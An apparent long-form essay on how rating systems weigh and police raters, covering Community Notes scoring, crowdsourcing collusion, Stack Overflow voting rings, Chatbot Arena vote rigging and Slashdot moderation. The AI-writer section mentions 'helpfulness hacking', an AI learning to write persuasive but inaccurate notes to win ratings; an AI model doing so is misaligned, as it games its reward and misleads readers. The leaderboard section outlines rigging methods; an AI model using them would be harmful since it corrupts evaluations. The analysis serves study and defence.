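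The table does not stop raters from earning weight on easy questions. Suppose a rater matches the method's answers on 87 of 90 easy questions and 3 of 10 contested ones. The rater's overall rate is 90%, so their next vote has a weight of 2.20, even on a contested question. If this rater chooses A and two 70% raters choose B, the method puts the chance of A at 62%. If the method used only this rater's record on contested questions, it would put the chance at 7%.

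Goyal and colleagues mention later methods that also estimate each question's difficulty, which can reduce the credit for easy ones. But a question can be contested without being difficult, and a rater with an excellent record on hard factual questions may still misreport on a political one.

Conformity causes a further problem, because adding up the weights is valid only if raters make mistakes independently. If four of the five 60% raters copy the fifth, the five have a total weight of 2.03 but provide only one rater's worth of evidence, 0.41. They also match one another more often, so the method will probably overestimate their accuracy. Some ways of updating weights are designed to keep raters honest, but Dawid and Skene's method assumes honesty and doesn't reward it.

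### How does Community Notes decide which notes to show?

On X, contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Many of the posts are political. Goyal and colleagues point out that a partisan rater can look reliable to a method like Dawid and Skene's simply by being predictable, or by agreeing with a consensus for political reasons. X's main algorithm therefore tries to separate a note's helpfulness from its political appeal. It predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

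μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a constant for the whole site, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, by the note's, fₙ. If they have the same sign, the algorithm predicts a higher rating and gives the note less credit for getting one. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the pattern of ratings, without being given anyone's politics, so a rater's viewpoint is a record of past agreement.

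According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note must have a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks. When a note has few ratings, the algorithm pulls its helpfulness score toward zero, as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero.

The next table compares two notes, each with 40 ratings, 32 of them "helpful". It assumes that every rater has a viewpoint of +0.5 or −0.5 and that none is unusually generous or harsh. It also sets μ at 0.17, the value that *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives for X's full dataset.

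| Who rated the note | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Passes both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people from each side, 16 of whom found it helpful | 0.51 | 0 | Yes |
| 32 people from one side, who all found it helpful, and 8 from the other, who all did not | 0.30 | 0.88 | No |

The notes would tie under a simple vote, but X's algorithm favours the one with support from both sides. So a large group of like-minded people can't get a note shown just by voting for it.

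Most notes never get a verdict. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, whose updated data run to June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) found that 87.1% of notes had the status "Needs More Ratings", 9.4% were "Helpful" and the rest were "Not Helpful". X has added other scoring models, including one in November 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so the 0.40 threshold doesn't determine every note's status.

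### Whose ratings does X count?

X has used two scores based on past agreement. The first, called Rating Impact, controls who may write notes. In 2022, when X was still called Twitter, new contributors started at zero and could write notes once they reached five. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Social Media Today, the score rises when someone rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later gets. The score falls when the rating is the opposite of that status.

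Suppose each match earns a point and each mismatch loses one. A newcomer who matches 90% of the time would need to rate about six notes that get a verdict before they could start writing. Only about 13% of notes get one, so a newcomer who picked notes at random would have to rate about 48. Newcomers who want to write soon therefore have a reason to choose notes that are obviously good or bad and skip the divisive ones.

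The company said the requirement had "increased average note quality so much" that it would apply to existing contributors too, according to a statement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*. The statement gave no figures. Newcomers may have learned from rating other people's notes, or the requirement may have kept out careless writers. It may also have kept out people whose honest views seldom match the consensus.

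The second score decides whose ratings count when X's algorithm makes its final estimate. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, as it stood in September 2024, defines a rater's score as

(s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of the rater's ratings eligible for scoring, and s is how many of those matched the note's final status. The penalty, h, is the number of extremely abusive notes the rater called helpful. A rater needed a score of at least 0.66. Truong and colleagues describe a similar rule requiring a two-thirds match in the version of the algorithm they used, from June 2025.

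A rater with 40 matches out of 50 eligible ratings would score 0.80. Calling one extremely abusive note helpful would reduce that score to 0.60, and X would stop counting that person's ratings in the final round. A rater with 160 matches out of 200 would also start at 0.80, but the same mistake would reduce the score only to 0.75, which is still above the cutoff.

X also required at least ten ratings. Anyone who had written notes needed at least five times as many found Helpful as found Not Helpful, so a person who often wrote bad notes could lose influence as a rater.

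This system is cruder than Dawid and Skene's. In the final round, a rater who matches 67% of the time counts fully and one who matches 65% doesn't count at all, though their log-odds weights would be 0.71 and 0.62. The rater at 67% also counts as much as one at 95%, whose log-odds weight would be 2.94.

Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings more closely follow a note's estimated helpfulness after the algorithm has adjusted for viewpoint. They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On widely seen notes, the method matched the standard algorithm's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. But they measured accuracy against the raters' own later consensus, because nobody had established which notes were truly helpful. An honest rater who disagreed with that consensus for non-political reasons would lose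 influence.

### Can raters still game the score?

A rating counts toward the score only if the rater makes it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first gets a status. X publishes its rating data after 48 hours, so without this rule people could look up old notes with clear verdicts and submit matching ratings.

The rule doesn't stop raters from predicting the verdict. In Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues' data, about 73% of the notes that got a verdict were Helpful, so a rater who called every note helpful without reading any would pass the 0.66 cutoff on average. Under Dawid and Skene's table of errors, that rater would get no weight. The penalty for abusive notes makes this strategy riskier, since one such note in every 100 eligible ratings would lower the score to 0.63. There is no evidence that people do this, and rating every note helpful might do little harm beyond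 adding noise.

The scoring rule penalizes honest dissent less than the agreement scores used for many paid raters. A rating doesn't affect a contributor's score if the note never gets a verdict. Divisive notes usually never get one, so a contributor can give an unpopular opinion on them at little risk.

The same rule protects people who rate dishonestly to keep a note from being shown. If the note stays at "Needs More Ratings", their ratings of it don't count toward their scores. If it is shown anyway, each of them has one mismatch. Someone who would otherwise match 90% of the time could reverse 30% of their ratings on notes that get verdicts and still have a score of 0.66.

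Voting against a note after X has shown it usually harms the rater's score even less. Under the 2024 rules, a late rating affected the note's status as much as an early one, but it didn't affect the rater's score unless the note later switched between Helpful and Not Helpful, which made ratings from before the latest switch eligible.

### How many dishonest raters would it take?

Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings so that they could set how helpful each note really was. In most tests, 10,750 raters gave about 1.84 million ratings to 20,000 notes. The researchers matched the number of ratings per note and per rater, and the overall mix of helpful and unhelpful ratings, to X's data.

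When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With the sparse ratings typical of X, it failed to publish roughly 40% or more of them in most tests, even though every rater was honest. When raters differed greatly in how generous they were, it missed more than 80%. A low publication rate on X is therefore not by itself evidence of manipulation.

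The researchers then added bad raters, who rated unhelpful notes honestly but rated helpful ones as if they were unhelpful. These raters acted independently. When there were few, the filter missed some, but they did little harm. As their numbers grew, the filter caught most of them. But when they reached about 12% of all raters, the filter stopped working, and the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

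The filter failed because it scored raters against verdicts they had helped to decide. Suppose 20 people, evenly split between the two sides, rate a note, and 82% of honest raters on each side would call it helpful. Calculated as in the table of two notes, its helpfulness score is about 0.45. If 12% of the raters always say "not helpful", the score falls to about 0.38 and the note stays hidden. The bad raters then avoid a mismatch, and the honest raters lose a match that would have raised their scores. Once enough verdicts have shifted, the bad raters' scores no longer stand out from those of the honest raters.

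Bad raters who targeted only notes with one political leaning had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every helpful note on that side. Notes on the other side were unaffected. When the researchers also made honest raters more polarised, or had them rate mostly notes from one side, the share needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes fell as low as 5%.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues counted about 605,000 people who had rated a note on X in the previous month, so 12% would be more than 70,000 people. A campaign against a few notes could be far smaller, since it would only need a large enough share of the people who rated those notes. Its members could also protect their scores by rating other notes honestly.

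The exact figure of 12% depends on the simulation's assumptions. Each person and note had a single number for political viewpoint, and the bad raters could recognise helpful notes. The test with independent bad raters had no political divide, and the researchers ran each combination of settings only once. They counted a note as published if it passed the two thresholds for helpfulness and viewpoint, but X also has other defences.

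*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by four members of X's Community Notes team and three Stanford researchers, discusses some of these defences. X looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, checks whether a note would still pass without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The paper describes itself as complementing Truong and colleagues' simulation and doesn't dispute its figures. These defences might raise the breaking point, but raters who bury notes independently would be harder to detect than a group whose members rate the same notes.

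Laprevotte's tests on real notes also suggest that suppressing a note is much easier than promoting one. Under X's existing system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could get only 4.0% of their targets published. Laprevotte proposes adding a rule that would publish notes with stronger support than several notes X has already published. With this rule, one account could suppress 5.6% of its targets, but five accounts could get 17.7% of theirs published.

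### Do people organise to vote notes down?

In March 2025, a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to "rate this community note as not helpful", according to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). The note corrected the channel's claim on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. It had become Helpful about three hours after someone proposed it. About a day later, it lost that status and X stopped showing it.

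CJR's reporters, from Columbia University's Tow Center, found at least twenty other appeals by Shadow of Ezra and a second channel, The General. Subscribers who responded would have voted after the verdict, when a false rating was unlikely to hurt their scores. But the reporters couldn't show how many subscribers voted or whether their votes hid the note.

Notes can also lose their status without a campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) studies notes that X showed and later hid, and warns that ratings can become more polarised once a note is on display. Many more people then see it, including supporters of the person it corrects. Some of them may honestly dislike the note and others may want it gone whatever it says, but their ratings look the same. New ratings can also help by removing a bad note that X published too soon.

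### Can people fake agreement between opponents?

Community Notes is harder to flood with votes than a simple poll, because a note needs support from people who usually disagree. But X uses past ratings to infer who usually disagrees, and people choose what to rate and how. Selvam and colleagues showed that a group could choose its ratings to make its accounts look like political opponents. If all the accounts then supported the same note, the algorithm would treat their support as agreement between opponents.

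In a simulation based on X's data from January 2025, 100 accounts spread themselves across most of the political range. The researchers then estimated how many extra ratings would push each recent note over the helpfulness threshold. Fewer than ten would be enough for up to 10.7% of notes in the lower half of the helpfulness scores, but for none of the notes with the very lowest scores, which were already low enough to count as Not Helpful.

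These results apply to the main algorithm without X's other defences, and they don't account for people who would see a newly published bad note and vote it down. Selvam and colleagues did not manipulate any notes on the live site. They also calculated that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's helpfulness score. This can happen when most of the raters are on one side and a more extreme person from the same side rejects the note, so an honest critic may unknowingly help publish it.

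An accuracy score would not reliably expose the fake opponents, because they can rate most notes much as a sincere partisan would. X responded by asking some contributors, through notifications and a special feed, to rate notes that it selects. If a note's score among these raters differs too much from its score among all raters, X won't show it as Helpful. To get past this check, a group would need enough accounts that X would happen to ask some of them about its note. An AI company that assigns comparisons to raters at random already has much of this protection, but would lose some of it by letting raters pick their own tasks.

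### How do these ratings reach AI systems?

AI systems now write many of the notes, and people's ratings decide which ones X shows. Li, De and colleagues (2025) set out this division of work in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, and X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one AI system built by X's team wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that became Helpful.

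Li and colleagues also proposed using the ratings for training, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft. The system would use these predictions to calculate the draft's likely helpfulness score and reward the AI writer for raising it. This method would reward notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, whereas ordinary RLHF often learns from a small group of paid raters.

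X's team has since built a version of this idea. Its system includes a Grok model with extra training on what people had found helpful. Another customised model blocks drafts that it predicts are unlikely to become Helpful. A further check compares the draft with up to 200 recent notes that succeeded or failed. Once a note is up for rating, the system checks its ratings every minute and can withdraw it after as few as three ratings.

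Strategic ratings can therefore affect the AI. If a campaign hides accurate notes on a topic, those notes may become examples of what to avoid. Three hostile early ratings could get a note withdrawn before other people see it, although the system requires high confidence when there are so few ratings. The rater filter also gives people whose ratings X ignores less say in which notes the AI learns from as successes.

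AI writers also have reputations, which determine how many notes they may submit. X calculates a writer's hit rate by subtracting Not Helpful notes from Helpful ones and dividing by all recent notes, except undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. By comparison, 10.4% of human notes became Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%.

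Developers who want a larger quota therefore have reason to steer their systems away from divisive posts. Suppose an AI writer has 100 notes, of which 20 are rated Helpful and none Not Helpful. If it adds 20 accurate notes on divisive topics, and each gets ten or more ratings but no verdict, its hit rate drops from 20% to below 17%. This reduces the AI writer's quota, whereas a human rater who gives an unpopular opinion on a divisive note usually loses nothing.

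### What did the designers worry about?

Li and colleagues list four risks. The most serious for AI training is "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI learns to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate. Human writers may also lose interest, notes may converge on a bland, inoffensive style, and raters may be unable to keep up with the number of notes. The list doesn't include raters who misreport what they think, although such raters could make each of these problems worse.

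X's team has done more to address rater overload than any other risk. In June 2026, its AI system wrote more than half of the Helpful notes, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers seven months of data, found that people gave 304 ratings for each successful AI note and 908 for each successful human one. Raters praised the AI notes for being direct, neutral and well sourced, but often complained that they were unnecessary.

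It is less clear whether AI is driving human writers away. Among posts with a Helpful note in June 2026, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues think people didn't add notes to the AI-only posts because they were satisfied with the AI's note. But some people may have stopped looking for posts to correct because an AI had usually written a note first. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that new writers had become less likely to write a second note within four months, a decline that began before X admitted AI writers.

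Miller and colleagues judge their system mainly by how many of its notes become Helpful and how quickly. Researchers can't detect helpfulness hacking from these figures, because a persuasive false note would count as a success. Earlier research found that Community Notes were usually accurate. In a study published in 2024, medical professionals judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 to be entirely accurate, but that was before AI systems wrote notes on X and learned from the ratings. Researchers could test for helpfulness hacking by asking specialists to check a random sample of recent Helpful notes without telling them which ones an AI had written.

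## How do raters collude, and how is it detected?

Raters can collude by sharing answers, by voting for one another, or by running several accounts each. Reputation systems give them more reason to collude, because a better score brings more work or influence, but also limit what a new account can do. Most detection methods flag raters who agree suspiciously often. This catches many colluders, but also some honest raters who follow the same guide or have similar tastes.

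### Sharing information about gold questions

Gold questions test raters properly only if raters can't tell them from ordinary ones. *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes how raters can identify gold questions by sharing information, even when they look identical to ordinary ones. Gold questions are expensive to write, so buyers reuse a small set, while each ordinary question goes to only a few raters. Raters who pool what they have seen can therefore work out which questions are probably tests, which helps them protect their scores.

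A longer study by the same researchers, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), replayed the records of real jobs in which people had classified political sentences. It assumed that all workers pooled information and answered carefully only when a question looked like a test. In a job with 230 workers, this would have saved about half the working time. Average accuracy on the gold questions would have dropped by only about 4% and stayed above the 70% cutoff, so the scores would have looked normal even though many of the other answers were guesses. But pooling needs wide participation. In another job, workers would have saved almost no time if only one in ten had taken part.

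Real workers behaved better than the simulation assumed. Checco and colleagues ran three versions of a task with 244 workers, who decided whether customer reviews mentioned a problem with the size or fit of clothes and shoes. In one version, a tool marked every gold question. Workers spent longer on the marked questions, but after the first three pages they still got 92% of the unmarked ones right, compared with 64% for workers without the tool. The researchers suggest that knowing where the tests were may have reduced stress. However, the buyer had supplied the tool, so workers may have suspected that someone was watching their other answers too.

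Buyers can make pooling harder by using more gold questions. In one of the jobs, raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added about 54% to the cost. Giving each worker new gold questions would offer better protection if the questions were different enough, but they take careful design. Buyers can also look for people who rush through the ordinary questions. Checco and colleagues warn that this may flag honest workers who are fast, or who take extra care when they recognise a test.

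For preference data, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using comparisons with a highly certain answer as gold questions, and acknowledges that gold questions can be vulnerable to collusion. Raters might not need to collude if the gold questions are noticeably easier than the rest. Suppose 10% of comparisons are gold questions, all with an obvious winner, and 30% of the others are just as obvious. A rater who judges only the obvious comparisons carefully would pass the gold questions while guessing on 63% of all comparisons.

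### Copying another rater's answers

Some workers collude only to avoid work. One person does the rating, the others copy it with small changes, and everyone gets paid. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) studied 123 people who rated products from 1 to 10 for a large online retailer. Afterwards, 36 of them admitted colluding, in about six groups of two to eleven people.

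The researchers looked for pairs of raters who departed from the average in the same way. They first subtracted each product's average rating, so that two people wouldn't look alike just because both liked a popular product. They then calculated

similarity = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two raters' distances from the average for product i, positive if above it and negative if below. The similarity is 1 if the raters depart from the average in exactly the same pattern and around 0 if their patterns are unrelated. Suppose one rater's distances on four products are 3, −2, 1 and −1, and another's are 2, −2, 2 and −1. Their similarity is 0.93, and the method flags any pair above 0.85.

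The detection method caught about 95% of the known copiers. About one in seven of the people it flagged had not admitted to copying. Some may have been honest raters with similar tastes, and others copiers who kept quiet.

Although the copiers weren't trying to promote any product, copying shifted the average rating by more than 5% for at least half of the products, and the largest shift was about 18%. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues corrected this by counting each suspected group as a single rater, with the group's average as its rating. The largest remaining error was below 3%.

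Copying also raises agreement scores, and Song, Liu and Zhang point out in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* that most methods for inferring correct labels are vulnerable to collusion. But the rating histories behind reputations can help expose copying, since a longer history gives a company more ratings to compare. In simulations, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' method was at least 99% accurate once each person had rated 25 products. But each simulated person's rating of one product was unrelated to their rating of the next, so the simulations can't show how often the method would accuse two people who simply have the same lasting tastes.

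### Why do honest raters look like copiers?

Companies train raters to apply the same guide, and the better raters apply it, the more they agree. The next table compares three pairs of raters on 1,000 questions with two possible answers, assuming that the guide makes one answer correct and that raters who work independently make unrelated mistakes.

| Pair | Questions on which they agree | Mistakes they share |
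|---|---|---|
| Two independent raters, each right 70% of the time | 580 | 90 |
| Two independent raters, each right 95% of the time | 905 | 2 or 3 |
| A rater who is right 95% of the time, and a copier who changes one answer in ten | 900 | 45 |

A company that looked only at agreement would suspect the two careful raters slightly more than the copier. Counting shared mistakes distinguishes the copier from the careful raters much better, but it requires an answer key. Honest raters can also share mistakes if the same unclear instruction misleads them. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues recommend their method only for opinions, because on questions with right answers it may flag people who agree because they are right. Rating chatbot answers often involves both kinds of question, since the guide settles some points and leaves others to the rater's taste.

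Large projects make false accusations more likely. Ten thousand contractors form about 50 million pairs, so a method that wrongly flagged one honest pair in a million would still flag about 50 honest pairs.

Counting a suspected group as one rater is less harsh than dismissing its members, but it can understate support for a minority view. Suppose ten raters choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one, and four of them sincerely prefer the gentle one. If the company mistakes those four for copiers and merges them, support for the gentle answer falls from 40% to 14%. It would be safer to give the suspected raters new comparisons while preventing them from communicating. Copiers would start to differ, while people with the same training or tastes would continue to agree.

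### Voting rings and reversed votes

On Stack Overflow, members of a voting ring upvote one another's posts to gain reputation and the privileges that come with it. The low threshold for upvoting, 15 points, does little to stop them, since a single accepted answer earns that many. In a discussion that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote, a member described new users who accepted one another's answers until they had enough points to vote.

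Requiring more points before an account can vote is a better defence. A member of Server Fault, the Stack Exchange site for system administrators, suspected that a fake account had downvoted several of his answers. A moderator replied, in *Does the serial down voting algorithm take previous behavior into account?* (2014), that such an account would first have needed 125 points, which would take a lot of dedication.

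Reputation can also protect people who get caught. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote a moderator who deleted an account because it had contributed little apart from votes for a ring that was "propping up low-quality or incorrect content". Other members of the ring, who had made more significant contributions, kept their accounts but received a strong warning, and employees cancelled their votes.

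Stack Overflow began cancelling suspicious votes automatically in December 2008. A few months later, its *More Voting Anomalies* (2009) announced that a daily program would also delete fake accounts used for voting and cancel votes that were too far from normal patterns. The company kept the exact checks secret so that people couldn't plan around them. It promised then not to ban or penalise anyone, but the site's help page on corrected votes now warns that deliberate manipulation could lead to a suspension.

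The program mostly reverses votes when one person votes on many of another person's posts within a short time, whatever the motive. According to the help page, members who lose points this way haven't necessarily done anything wrong. A false alarm therefore does fairly little harm. An innocent member loses some points, whereas a paid rater whom a company wrongly removes for collusion loses income.

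Slower voting is harder to catch. In *Undetectable micro serial downvoting*, a member complained that some people evade the detection program by spreading a few hostile votes over many months. The complaint doesn't show how common this is, and a stricter program would reverse more sincere votes. During some site evaluations, one person posted many answers to the same question, and the existing program wrongly treated legitimate votes for those answers as fraud. Adam Lear, a Stack Exchange employee, called this "a very, very narrow edge case".

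Outsiders can't see who voted for whom, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for voting rings in the public record of questions and answers. They started with 21,072 people who had answered a question from someone who had answered one of theirs. Among these, they searched for isolated groups whose members answered one another unusually fast, accepted all of one another's answers, or posted very similar material. Separately, they looked for sudden jumps in a person's reputation.

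Stack Overflow had removed points from about 60% to 80% of the people these methods flagged, but losing points doesn't prove that someone colluded. In the suspicious groups, the site had often penalised only one or two members. The researchers think the rest had escaped detection, but some may have been innocent. For example, two specialists in an obscure programming language might answer each other quickly and often because nobody else can.

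### One person with many accounts

A person who runs several accounts can do alone what a voting ring does. Agreement scores give them more reason to do so, because the accounts can raise one another's scores by giving the same answers. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of research, describes a defence that groups accounts with similar answers, then uses gold questions to decide which groups are fake. It notes that the person running the accounts may recognise the gold questions and answer them correctly.

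Reputation helps against collusion if new accounts have little influence. Suppose a site ignores an account's ratings until it has made 200 good contributions, each of which takes five minutes. Someone who wants 20 influential accounts must then work for about 333 hours. On a volunteer site that work is unpaid, but a paid rater would earn about $5,000 for it at $15 an hour, so a trial period alone does little to discourage people from running many paid accounts. An AI company has to rely more on identity checks, which people can evade by renting approved accounts.

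Assigning tasks at random makes extra accounts less useful. Suppose five raters judge each comparison and one person controls 10% of a large pool of accounts. If the company assigns raters at random, that person will control a majority on less than 1% of comparisons. If raters choose their own tasks, the same person could put three accounts on any open comparison and decide its result. All three accounts would also get credit for matching the majority.

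### What happens when voters have no reputation?

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, relied on largely anonymous votes. A visitor typed a prompt, compared answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The site then revealed the models' names and used the votes to calculate the models' Bradley–Terry scores. Visitors had no reason to conform because they had no rater scores to protect. But a high rank was valuable publicity, and anyone who wanted to promote a model could vote without first building a reputation.

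Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that software could recognise a chosen model from its answers more than 95% of the time. They then simulated dishonest voting in an offline copy of the site. Roughly a thousand votes could change a leading model's rank. An attacker would also have to sit through many comparisons in which the chosen model didn't appear:

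| Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|
| From 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The last column matters for defence. If the site limited each account to 100 votes, an attacker would need four accounts to move the fifth-ranked model up one place. If it instead limited each account to 100 comparisons, including those where the person doesn't vote, the attacker would need 180 accounts.

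*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could also promote a model by voting in comparisons that don't include it. This works because Bradley–Terry scores depend on all the results together. If model A has often beaten model B, a vote that raises B's score also raises A's slightly. In simulations that added votes to about 1.7 million real ones, hundreds of dishonest votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000 votes and perfect knowledge of which models were answering, the attack raised models by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted dishonestly only if the chosen model appeared. In a more realistic test with 25 models and imperfect recognition, the average gain was three to five places.

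Neither team manipulated the live rankings, and in January 2025 Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to do so. The site already had bot protection, limited how fast people could vote, and checked for malicious users. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. Huang and colleagues expected these measures to make an attack much more expensive but not impossible. They also noted that requiring logins may change how people use the site.

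One proposed check for malicious users, somewhat like an agreement score, compares a person's votes with those expected from ordinary users and flags large differences. It caught simulated attackers who voted randomly in comparisons that didn't include their chosen model, but attackers could easily avoid it by following the public rankings in those comparisons. The site could publish slightly altered scores to mislead attackers, but this would make the ranking less accurate for everyone.

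Min and colleagues tested a filter that screens individual votes rather than voters. At its strictest setting, it discards any vote for a model whose chance of winning, based on past results, is below 30%. Dishonest votes still raised the chosen model by six or seven places, down from as many as ten with a looser filter. The filter would also discard honest votes. If 75% of people prefer model A to model B, it would throw out every vote for B.

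## Does rating the raters help?

A second layer of reviewers can catch raters who don't read what they rate. It is less effective against raters who read carefully and then give the popular answer, because the reviewers often like that answer too. The evidence comes from Slashdot, Stack Exchange and one experiment with paid crowdworkers. No comparable test on people who rate AI output appears to be public, although suppliers such as Outlier have raters review one another's work.

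### How did Slashdot pick its moderators?

Slashdot's founder, Rob Malda, wrote in *Slashdot Moderation* (1999) that he began with about 25 moderators he had picked himself. When they couldn't keep up, he added 400 people who had written good comments, and soon revoked the access of several dozen for abuse. He then opened the job to most regular readers but gave each one very little power.

The site gave each member a score called karma, which rose when moderators rated the member's comments up and fell when they rated them down. Members were eligible to moderate if their karma wasn't negative, their account wasn't among the newest few thousand, and they read the site about as often as the average member. Every 30 minutes, the software gave tokens to some of the eligible members, with more tokens given out when there were more new comments. Anyone who collected enough tokens became a moderator,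 with five points to use within three days.

Each point raised or lowered one comment's score by one, on a scale from −1 to 5, and the moderator had to choose a reason such as "Insightful" or "Troll". The points expired so that nobody could save them for an argument they cared about. For similar reasons, moderators couldn't comment in a discussion they had moderated.

At first, readers who thought a moderation was unfair complained to Malda, who usually disagreed but sometimes revoked the moderator's access. Slashdot then handed much of this work to its readers through meta-moderation, in which people review the decisions of raters or moderators. A mailing-list message from 2001, *Smalltalk & Squeak featured on Slashdot*, quotes the instructions. Each reader got ten random moderations from the previous few weeks, and moderators with poor results would "cease to be eligible". The reader saw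 the comment and the moderator's reason, but not the moderator's name, and marked the moderation fair or unfair. These marks raised or lowered the moderator's karma.

### Why did Slashdot cap karma and hide the number?

By 2002, Slashdot had capped members' karma. Its FAQ explained that some people would otherwise accumulate such high scores that moderation no longer affected them. O'Reilly's *Moderation Configuration Variables* lists the default settings of Slash, the site's software. Karma ran from −25 to 50, and members with more than 25 could post comments that started one point higher. If each downward moderation removes one point of karma, a member at the cap loses this bonus after 25 of them, while a member with 1,000 points and no cap would lose it only after 975.

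Slashdot also replaced the karma number with one of six words, from "Terrible" to "Excellent", because members were treating karma like the score in a video game. Members could no longer see whether one more popular comment had raised their karma within a band, but they could still try to reach the next band. TurnKey Linux's *An experiment* describes a user who wrote seven comments to a formula. Six of them reached the top score of 5 and the other reached 4, and the user's karma rose from neutral to excellent in 48 hours.

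That was one person's informal test, but it points to a weakness in the design. Slashdot chose its moderators largely by how much other moderators had liked their writing, which doesn't necessarily make them good at moderating.

### Did readers think the moderators were fair?

Rating the raters mostly helps. *Slash(dot) and Burn* (Lampe and Resnick, 2004) studied Slashdot's records for June and July 2003, which covered 489,948 comments, 293,608 moderations and about 1.58 million meta-moderations. Meta-moderators agreed with 92% of the moderations they judged, including 94% of the positive ones but only 77% of the negative ones.

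Only 14% of moderators never got an "unfair" verdict, but just 453 people, about 2% of moderators, had more unfair verdicts than fair ones. Earlier in 2003, Slashdot had published similar figures for its paid editors, who had unlimited points. Readers agreed with 83.6% of the editors' negative moderations and 79.1% of everyone else's. The editors often used their points to remove floods of junk, which are easy to agree on, so the gap doesn't show that they had better judgment.

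Some meta-moderators may have marked everything fair without reading it. If 30% of the verdicts came from such people, the others must have found about 33% of negative moderations unfair, rather than the overall 23%. Still, the large difference between verdicts on positive and negative moderations shows that many people were paying attention, because anyone who approved everything would have treated both kinds alike.

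Moderators who wanted to protect their karma had good reason to avoid lowering comments' scores, because meta-moderators were almost four times as likely to judge a negative moderation "unfair" as a positive one. Moderators did favor positive moderations, which made up 79% of the total, but Slashdot's guidelines also told them to concentrate on promoting good comments. Lampe and Resnick had no data from a period without meta-moderation, so their figures can't show whether it made moderators fairer, more cautious or neither.

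### Which comments did the moderators miss?

Moderators were often too late to help readers. Half of the comments on a typical story appeared within 174 minutes, but more than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than that to get there. Bad comments moved faster, and half of those that moderators pushed down to 0 or −1 got there within 28 minutes.

Moderators chose what to read, and they paid far more attention to some comments than others:

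| Kind of comment | Share that received any moderation |
|---|---|
| Among the first fifth posted on a story | 59% |
| In the middle of the conversation | 25% |
| Among the last fifth | 7% |
| Started a new thread | 48% |
| Replied to another comment | 22% |
| Started with a score of 2 | 30% |
| Started with a score of −1 | 9% |

Late comments and replies may simply have been worse. Lampe and Resnick still found the same differences after allowing for the writer's karma and anonymity and the comment's length, though these are rough measures of quality. They also wrote that comments with higher starting scores got their first moderation sooner, but their figures show the opposite. The time to first moderation rose from 37 minutes for comments that started at −1 to 108 minutes for those that started at 2.

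Uncorrected mistakes are better evidence of neglect. Meta-moderation changed the moderator's karma but not the comment's score, so a wrongly lowered comment stayed low unless another moderator raised it. When at least two-thirds of meta-moderators called a moderation unfair, another moderator reversed it only 40% of the time if it was negative and 34% if it was positive. Moderators reversed only 25% of unfair negative moderations on comments with a score of −1, compared with 57% on comments with a score of 4. Many readers had set the site to hide low-scoring comments, so fewer people could notice the mistakes.

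An AI company could make the same error by removing a bad rater but keeping the rater's old labels. For the check to improve the data, the company would have to at least discard those labels, and ideally collect them again.

### What became of meta-moderation?

Malda later announced in a Slashdot journal entry that plus and minus buttons would replace "fair" and "unfair", and that readers would judge whether the comment was good or bad for them. He marked down most of the top-rated jokes because he didn't find them funny. Readers could judge more than ten items a day, but each one beyond the tenth counted for less.

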